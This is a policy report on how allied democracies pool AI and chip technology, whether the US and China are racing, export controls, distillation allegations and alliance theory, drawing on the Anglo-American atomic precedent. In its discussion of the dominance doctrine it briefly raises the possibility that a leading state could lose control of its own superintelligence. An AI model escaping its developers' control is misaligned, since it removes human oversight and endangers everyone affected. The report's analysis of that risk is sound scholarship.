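# Allied democracies, frontier technology and the race with rival states

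## Background: who holds what, and what allies can share

The United States and its democratic allies increasingly make joint arrangements on advanced technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on. Some arrangements keep chips and machines out of China. Others secure minerals, or let one country's ministries and companies use another's AI systems. Governments often give rivalry with China as the reason. Pooling is the general term for these arrangements, in which allies combine or share technology, inputs, money, knowledge or access instead of each providing its own.

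What allies can pool depends on what each of them has. Companies in half a dozen allied countries make the machines, materials and parts needed to make advanced AI chips. Most of the finished chips end up in the United States, and American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the leading models.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the leading American developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet.

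Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can download, run and alter the models. According to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, these models are appealing because they cost far less to use, they run on hardware the user controls, and nobody can revoke access to them. Chinese developers have made cheap, near-frontier open-weight models their main offer to the world. A licence can still limit what users may lawfully do. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama model family, whose licence prohibits most military applications.

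Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a model costs a huge amount however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The newsletter ChinaTalk uses this unit in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) but warns that it leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

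Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can put many questions to a rival's model through its ordinary paid service and train its own model on the answers, without seeing the rival's weights. Rhodium Group lists distillation, chip smuggling and renting foreign data centres as the ways Chinese developers partly make up for their shortage of chips.

An export control is a law that lets a government forbid the transfer of a technology to foreigners or require a license for it. American controls also cover some goods made abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington can stop a Dutch or South Korean company from selling goods to China if the company made them with even a minimal amount of US technology, as the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute explains in *Pax Silica*.

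China has export controls too. In 2023 it restricted gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics makers need. In October 2025 it announced that foreign-made magnets, and products containing them, would need a licence if they contained as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Nearly all such magnets contain these two rare earths. Beijing then delayed the rule for a year under a trade truce reached in Busan. The truce runs out in January 2027, and a US-Chinese summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 ended without an extension, as the historian Chris Miller reported in *The chip war's next battleground*.

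### The supply chain, step by step

The supply chain begins with minerals, where China dominates. According to Rhodium Group, China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. For rare earths, Elcano Royal Institute puts its share at 69% of mining and almost 90% of refining. China also produces about 79% of the world's germanium. The germanium market is tiny, but it matters because the metal goes into the cores of fibre-optic cables, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. New rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years to open, so this dependence will last into the 2030s whatever governments decide now.

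Chip design is mostly American. Nvidia and AMD lead it, using design software from companies such as Synopsys in the United States and Siemens in Germany.

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and makes much of the other equipment. *Tech race* (European Council on Foreign Relations, November 2026) found that the G7 and EU economies, together with South Korea and Taiwan, still provided 81% of China's imports of chip-making equipment in 2024, down from 89% a decade earlier. Japan alone supplied 30% and the Netherlands 21%.

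Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most advanced process that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, and the technology company Huawei run at scale is 7-nanometre (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). TSMC's capacity in more advanced processes is over eleven times as large as their 7-nanometre capacity.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the world market, and the American company Micron has the rest. US controls ban the sale of this memory to China, and Rhodium Group considers the memory supply a tighter limit on Chinese AI chips than the processor supply. It estimates that China could make enough processors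 for 1.2 million to 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027. China has not yet proven that it can make the memory for them.

Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share at home. Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to market figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). These shares are based on the number of chips shipped, but chips differ greatly in power. The research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

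The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but electricity is its weak point. Rhodium Group expects China to have enough spare power by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. But Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, which cuts the useful equivalent to roughly 110 gigawatts.

The United States and China dominate the last step, training models. Of the 64 best language models that the European Council on Foreign Relations counts, 63 are American or Chinese. The exception is Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. It is about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones.

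No country has every part of the supply chain. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points on it where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. Rhodium Group argues that only China has a credible path to doing nearly everything alone, and that American, Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch firms together produce the American lead in chips. Several allies could therefore halt advanced chip production, but almost none can train a frontier model. The Netherlands, for example, has great power to withhold what its firms supply, but that power does not by itself give it any AI.

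### Shares of world compute

The newest estimate, which Epoch AI based on customs and production records and published in October 2026, is that about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The EU has about 5%, a figure that Abecassis and colleagues gave in November 2025 alongside 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Those US and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI data of May 2025. A mid-2026 estimate in *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project on Europe's future in AI, is also roughly 5%, but it includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share may now be smaller.

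China's share of AI compute is the hardest to estimate. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11.5% measured by electrical power but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per unit of power. ChinaTalk used two separate methods to reach an estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That would be about a sixth of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. ChinaTalk considers its figure accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. On any of these central estimates, the United States has at least four times as much compute as China, but the estimates are too rough to show how well the export controls are working.

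National shares also don't show who owns the compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government can license, forbid or subsidise what these companies do with their chips, but it has no comparable stock of its own to share, so an ally that wants compute has to deal with companies such as Microsoft as well as with the US government.

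### What allies can share

Forms of pooling range from the least demanding, in which partners only have to refuse something to outsiders, to the most demanding, in which they build and own a system together.

The weakest form of pooling is common denial, in which allies agree to keep a technology from a rival. The partners combine their controls, but none of them receives anything. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes close cooperation of this kind between the EU and the United States after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Denial aimed at China has been less voluntary. ASML stopped selling its advanced lithography machines there under American pressure, and the MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was considering in August 2026, would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict even repairs and spare parts for controlled machines in Chinese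 factories. The cost falls on the suppliers. Firms from the G7, the EU, South Korea and Taiwan shipped $38 billion of chip-making equipment to China in 2024.

Allies can also secure their supply of inputs by investing together in mines, refineries and factories, so that no rival can cut them off. One example is the US-Japan Framework Agreement, which partly covers critical materials for AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. Another is Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025 on chip supply chains. Such investment is expensive because Chinese refiners are so large that a new competitor may not survive without guaranteed buyers or a minimum price.

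When allies test models together, they begin to exchange knowledge about the models themselves. In 2026 the United States and the United Kingdom jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*. Partners in such work share methods and findings without having to give each other a model.

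Access to finished models goes further, because it lets the ally use the technology. Under the American AI Export Program, US companies offer other countries packages of chips, cloud services and models, with financial and diplomatic support from the government. The buyer can normally use a closed model, but the seller keeps the weights and so can switch the service off. The Atlantic Council reports that fear of this "kill switch" is pushing Europeans and others towards systems of their own. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, who make part of the supply chain and so have something to bargain with, from clients, who can buy only on Washington's terms.

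The fullest form of sharing is joint development, in which several states train a frontier model together and share control of it. The clearest example so far is a proposal by Abecassis and colleagues for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real strength in AI, to combine their compute, researchers and data. They cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Their argument starts from the fixed cost of training, which they project will rise from $0.5 billion for a leading run in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, while the computing cluster behind it will go from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. A group could pay this, but a single mid-sized state probably could not. The obvious difficulty is that these countries have little compute to combine. By the proposal's own count, the G7 countries other than the United States together had about 7% as much AI compute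 as the United States in October 2025. The plan therefore depends on data centres that Europe has yet to build and on finding cheaper ways to train.

### Who counts as an allied democracy

In this report, the allied democracies are the United States, the democracies that have a defence treaty with it, and the democracies in the EU. Besides EU members, they include Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Taiwan is a democracy without such a treaty, but this report includes it because its factories are too important to ignore. Other lists differ. Rhodium Group's "G7+" bloc, for example, also includes Israel and Mexico, which have no defence treaty with the United States either.

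Actual technology partnerships do not closely follow treaty alliances or shared democracy, and rivalry with China alone does not explain all of them. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are both founding members of Pax Silica, but neither has a defence treaty with the United States. The Emirates is not a democracy, and one party has governed Singapore since independence. India is a democracy that avoids formal alliances but has an AI partnership with the United States. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment so as to depend less on both the United States and China, as GZERO Media reported in *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*.

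Three questions follow. Does rivalry with China cause allies to pool their technology, or do money, American pressure and fear of dependence on the United States explain more of it? Are the usual justifications for pooling sound? And when governments and companies think of AI as a race, how does that affect safety, the pace of development and decisions about deployment?

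## Competition, race and arms race: which of these is under way

Politicians and executives use "competition", "race" and "arms race" almost interchangeably when they talk about AI, but the terms describe different situations. The case for hurrying depends on which one applies.

Two countries compete when each tries to do better than the other at something. Competition need not have an end, and both sides can benefit from it. A race is a contest in which the sides pursue the same goal, gain from reaching it first, and speed up in response to each other. If the goals differ, or if finishing second does little harm, neither side has much to fear from slowing down. If neither side's pace depends on the other's, ending the rivalry would not slow either of them. An arms race meets all three conditions for a race, and its goal is military power.

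The answers can differ for governments and for companies. An American developer may be racing other American developers while the two governments only compete.

### What each side says it wants

The US government says plainly that it is in a race. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and has announced that it wants global dominance in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human.

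Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI widely. Beijing's AI+ Initiative aims to bring AI into the economy and government, and officials also stress "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Even Anthropic's *2028* (2026), in which the American developer calls for tighter controls on China, describes Beijing's priorities this way. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in Chinese officials' public statements or actions that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Such evidence would not reveal a secret programme, and they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

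Anthropic believes the Chinese Communist Party badly wants China to be the leading AI power, and points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and chips. That is probably right, but a government can want to lead in AI without aiming at superintelligence. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists twelve things in which a country could lead, from test scores and cyber defence to robotics and technical education. Both countries could say they were ahead if the United States had the best model while China had AI in more factories.

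Chinese companies sound more like American ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba with Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Its evidence is a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI, a somewhat smaller ambition than superintelligence, the company's primary objective. Other Chinese developers have been more modest in practice. Short of advanced chips, they have released dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, according to the German broadcaster DW.

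The companies largely share a goal, since they all build general-purpose models and try to make them more capable. The two governments share the looser aim of leading in AI. There is little evidence that both want superintelligence, and hardly any that the Chinese government does.

### How far apart the best models are

Analysts measure the American lead in months by finding when American models had the same ability as the best Chinese model. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, did this in April 2026 for V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

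CAISI adapted a method that psychologists developed for marking examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model therefore has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of questions. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

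DeepSeek's own results put the lag at only about two months. But DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two sets of questions that are not public. The choice of tests matters because V4 Pro was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and 34 points behind on CAISI's private programming test.

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had closed the gap at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that newer American models had pushed Kimi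 K3 down to ninth by mid-September.

Kimi K3 had also done much worse at hacking than its overall rank suggested. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the joint British and American tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 turned none of them into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so with about 20.

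Two results from the autumn seem to contradict each other. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) soon repeated the figure, so China's state press also tracks the gap. In late November, however, the best American model scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

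Both figures can be right, because the American companies released stronger models between the two measurements and Artificial Analysis changed its method in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. A percentage gap in scores is also a poor guide to how far ahead one side is in time. When the leading models answer most of a test correctly, their scores are close even if their performance on harder work differs widely.

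The longest record is Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. It shows that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. Tom's Hardware suggests that the overall gap could now grow to nine months, but that is a projection. An American lead of four to nine months fits nearly all of this evidence.

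The gap in compute is much wider, at about seven to one by Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, and may still be growing. According to an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei's output of computing power will fall from about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. Foreign chips have also become harder for Chinese companies to access. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly had to delay its releases.

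### Distillation and the September advisory

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, and the US government believes distillation explains how. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused them of using aggressive and targeted distillation to extract capabilities from American models. The agencies' advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

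Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted one unnamed American official saying that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere use it, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

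If Chinese companies have distilled American models, as alleged, they want the same capabilities that American companies have. Distillation is weaker evidence that they are racing to be first. A developer can distil only a model that already exists, so distillation can help it keep up but cannot put it ahead. A developer trying to reach superintelligence first would at some point have to make progress without a better model to distil.

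### What the leader would win

The strongest argument that there is a prize for coming first is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. It runs as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts.
2. Better AI then produces still better AI, and even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that defeat everyone else's, possibly including nuclear forces.
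4. The leader can now stop all rival AI programmes, by threat or by force, and stay on top for good.

The argument also assumes that the leader keeps control of its own superintelligence, which many researchers doubt. If all these assumptions hold, a lead of a few months at the critical moment is worth almost anything.

Some of this is happening, since AI already does an important part of the engineering work in AI companies. According to the second step, the leader's advantage should grow steadily once AI research is largely automatic, but the American lead has not grown steadily since 2023. Believers in the doctrine can reply that the runaway phase has not begun, or that distillation and smuggled chips have kept the gap small. The third step is harder to judge because nobody can yet test the claims made against it. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon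 thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon steal the leader's secrets.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, thinks there are two contests. Nearly all countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, so it makes no sense for them to race. For the United States and China, however, he considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most compute and the best researchers help to decide which of them dominates the world. His own evidence fits this second claim badly. He finds that open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in three to six months, and since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. If rivals can copy a leader's achievement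 that quickly, the leader gains only a short head start and has to keep advancing to stay ahead.

A head start can still be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything similar. Kimi K3's poor hacking results in July suggest that this advantage lasted for at least three months.

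Anthropic avoids calling the whole contest a race because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a lasting struggle for advantage on four fronts: how capable the models are, how widely each country uses AI at home, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and which societies stay stable through the economic upheaval. This seems a better description of what has happened so far. Yet the same paper urges Washington to act quickly to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and warns that the chance may pass. Setting such a deadline treats the contest much like a race. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter controls on its Chinese rivals.

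On present evidence, coming first brings repeated, temporary advantages, and a single decisive prize is still conjecture. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* similarly argues that none of the governments and companies involved has a clear idea of what winning would look like. Belief in such a prize can still make people hurry, even if it does not exist.

### Who is responding to whom

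The two sides are most clearly responding to each other in chips. The United States imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022 and widened them several times. China answered with restrictions on minerals, and in late 2025 it began requiring its chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese-made equipment when they add capacity. Former ASML engineers built a copy of the company's most advanced lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, although Späth could not establish whether it fully worked as of June 2026. The United States responded by extending its controls to spare parts and components.

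Even here, some of China's effort would have happened without the rivalry. As Anthropic points out, Beijing started its main programmes for the chip industry years before the American controls.

In developing models, American companies seem to respond mostly to one another, their nearest rivals. In November 2026 almost every leading Western developer had a model that ranked above the best Chinese one. Meta, Google, OpenAI and others have offered top researchers contracts worth around $100 million or more, bidding mainly against one another. If China stopped developing AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers and staff. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai's results on public tests directly affect its share price.

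AI spending is rising in both the United States and China, but this does not show that either country is reacting to the other. China's four largest internet companies have committed $84 billion to AI infrastructure by 2027. Announced investment in the American-led Stargate project alone is $500 billion. Both sums could reflect only what the companies expect to earn.

American chip sales are some evidence against the view that the US government is racing to superintelligence. In April 2025 it banned exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. A government that thought superintelligence was close, and that coming first would be decisive, would be unlikely to sell its rival the advanced chips that the rival most lacks. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the US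 government has not consistently acted as if it were racing. However, it might see itself as racing and still sell chips for the revenue, or to keep Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers. The tighter rental rules of autumn 2026 also suggest that it is racing.

The American government responds to China in both its rhetoric and its regulation. Trump and other opponents of AI regulation often argue that rules would let China get ahead, even though China has been months behind on nearly every broad measure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks that many Americans mistake what Beijing plans for what it has achieved, and its large supplies of electricity, data and engineers for useful AI capability. Electricity, for example, does little for a country that lacks the chips to use it. Her argument suggests that part of the American effort is a response to the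 belief that China is closer than test results show.

### Is it an arms race?

The American and Chinese armed forces both use AI. Späth reports that in February 2026 the US military used a system that included Anthropic's Claude to help choose over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also reports that Chinese strategists see AI as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually overtake it. In this narrower field, both sides have a military purpose, and at least one is plainly responding to the other.

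Frontier models are different, because private companies build them mainly for paying customers. The analyst Paul Triolo argued in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that all the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with few or no links to the military. This is compatible with Anthropic's report, since an army can buy or download a model built for other uses. It does mean that military demand is unlikely to set the pace of development. Rendall and colleagues add that there is much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies even publish the weights of many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they regarded them as weapons.

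The United States and China are competing across all of AI. Their competition in chip-making is close to a race, because each wants control of the same technology and responds to the other's measures with its own. The leading companies are also racing, though the American ones mainly race each other. Military use of AI has begun to look like an arms race. The evidence does not show that the two states are racing to superintelligence. The American government talks about such a race but does not always act as if it were in one, and China has not visibly joined it.

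That could change quickly. Triolo called the arms race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because each government's fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage gives it a reason to start racing. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. The danger is greatest if leaders in Beijing come to believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since they would then be months behind in a contest they thought they had to win.

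## Does rivalry make allies pool their technology?

Governments often present technology agreements with allies as a natural response to China. The reasoning has four premises:

1. A rival threatens several states.
2. None of them can match the rival alone.
3. Sharing technology costs them less than developing it separately.
4. States choose the cheapest way to protect themselves.

If all four premises are true, the threatened states will pool their technology. The second premise is doubtful for the United States, which leads China in both compute and models. But the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make its chips, so by this argument it has a better reason to pool chip-making technology than models.

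### Balancing against power or against threat

Balancing is a state's effort to match a rival's power by building its own strength or by joining with others. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known theory of it in 1979. In his view, states fear any state that becomes much stronger than the rest because no world government protects them from one another. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) quotes Waltz's prediction that secondary states, if free to choose, "flock to the weaker side".

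This theory is wrong about AI. It predicts that Japan and Germany would help China, or at least pool their technology with each other, because the United States is the stronger side. Waltz's former student Stephen Walt noticed the same problem in the Cold War. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet most of the rich countries allied with the United States.

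Walt argued that states balance against the greatest threat, which need not be the greatest power. A state is more threatening if it is powerful, close, well armed for attack, and seems intent on changing things by force. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was much closer to Western Europe and Japan and had an army designed for conquest. In a 2024 interview with the Fletcher Security Review, *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism*, Walt said that Asian countries have responded to China in the same way since Xi Jinping became president, reacting both to its growing power and to signs that it wants to alter the status quo. He added that he was probably not the most objective judge of his own theory.

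The theory implies that Japan and Taiwan have more reason to pool their technology against China than the Netherlands does, because Russia is the nearer danger to the Dutch. Dutch reluctance to stop selling lithography machines to China fits this well. Japan fits less well, since the MATCH Act would put the same pressure on it as on the Netherlands. The theory can also loosely explain pooling against the United States, such as President Macron's proposal to share computing power. The threat there is that Washington might cut off a service, which is very different from the invasions Walt had in mind.

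Walt's theory explains who allies with whom, but not what they share. A state can balance against a rival by building its own AI, and it can sign a defence treaty without sharing its designs. Official statements about a common enemy are weak evidence of motive, because invoking one is useful in bargaining. Walt quotes a French director of the World Bank who, early in the Cold War, said the Communist danger had made America generous to Europe and added, "We must keep up this indispensable Communist scare."

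### Why smaller allies leave the bill to others

Even allies who agree about the threat may free ride, enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) used free riding to explain why NATO's smaller members spent a lower percentage of their income on defence than its larger members, even though many of the smaller ones were closer to the Soviet Union than the United States was.

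They start from the idea that an alliance produces a collective good. If NATO deters a Soviet attack, all its members are safer whether or not they paid, and protecting one more member usually costs little. Each government therefore buys defence only until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that government, ignoring what the unit is worth to its allies.

Suppose three allies can buy units of a shared defence against cyberattacks. The first unit costs 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on, whoever buys it. Every unit protects all three allies and is worth 6 to the largest, 3 to the middle one and 1 to the smallest.

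The largest ally keeps buying until a unit costs 6, so it buys six units. The smaller allies expect this and buy nothing, because the seventh unit would cost 7, which is more than it is worth to either of them. Yet the seventh unit is worth 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 to the three together. Jointly, they would do best to buy ten units, since the tenth unit costs 10.

The six units cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, and the largest ally pays all of it but gets 60% of the benefit. The remaining four units would cost 34 and be worth 40 to the group, but the largest ally would not buy them alone because they are worth only 24 to it. The table gives each ally's benefit minus its costs under three arrangements.

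| Arrangement | Largest ally | Middle ally | Smallest ally | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six units, largest ally pays | 15 | 18 | 6 | 39 |
| Ten units, allies split the whole cost 6:3:1 | 27 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Ten units, largest ally pays for six, allies split the rest 6:3:1 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 6.6 | 45 |

The two smaller allies would lose if all three split the whole cost in proportion to benefit, so they have a reason to refuse this seemingly fair arrangement. All three gain if the largest keeps paying for the first six units and they split only the cost of the extra four. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy also depends on members sharing the cost of additional units in proportion to what each gains from them.

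They tested the theory on NATO's 14 members with armed forces in 1964. The rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. This supports the theory, although 14 countries are a small sample. The clearest exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so it wanted soldiers for its own purposes.

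Olson and Zeckhauser expect allies to contribute more when they get such private benefits. They even conclude that distrust among members can strengthen an alliance, because each then arms partly against the others. They also expect less free riding in an all-out war. Britain, for example, did not reduce its effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

Export controls suffer badly from free riding. If ASML stops selling machines to China, the Netherlands loses the sales, while every country that fears Chinese AI gains, including those with nothing to withhold. The burden falls on the ally that owns the scarce technology, which may not be the largest. Free riding is a much smaller problem for access to AI models and chips, because the supplier can refuse anyone who does not pay. The main question there is whether the supplier wants to share.

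### Leaks and lost advantages

A supplier may refuse to share technology because it fears a leak. A state that shares a secret has to rely on its partner's security as well as its own. If each holder has a 5% chance of losing the secret in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 5% with one holder and about 14% with three, if the chances are independent. Even if the secret never leaks, the partner may use it to compete for customers or to act more independently.

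Leaks are a particularly serious risk for frontier AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Someone who stole the design of an early atomic bomb still needed uranium or plutonium and the huge plants to produce it. Even so, fear of atomic leaks disrupted cooperation between Britain and the United States for more than a decade.

### The atomic precedent

Britain and the United States shared enemies in the Second World War and the Cold War but repeatedly changed their minds about sharing the bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* begins in 1940, when Britain was ahead in the science. By September 1941, Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they were ahead. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific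 adviser, had warned Churchill that whoever possessed a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that, however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

A year later the positions had reversed. The American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot enrichment plant, and the Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists join. Each country was least willing to share when it believed it was ahead.

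Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff in August 1943. Their *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) gives much the same reasons as the four premises. They wrote that the bomb was vital to the common safety, that the two countries could build it sooner by pooling their "brains and resources", and that duplicating large plants would waste scarce wartime supplies. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling third parties about it.

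The agreement pooled only some of the two countries' work. Their scientists could exchange information freely if they worked on the same problem. Exchanges about the design and operation of large plants needed separate approval from a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, its president would decide what commercial use Britain could make of the work after the war.

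This distinction between science and plants became the main point of dispute after the war. Arneson recounts the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Britain then decided to build reactors to produce plutonium and asked for American help. President Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. American officials also disliked the idea of helping to build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

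Congress went further with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The first version provided for some exchange of scientific information with other countries. While Congress was debating it, the public learned of a large Soviet spy network in Canada, and supporters of secrecy gained influence. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". The final law covered civilian as well as military information and allowed the death penalty for passing it on.

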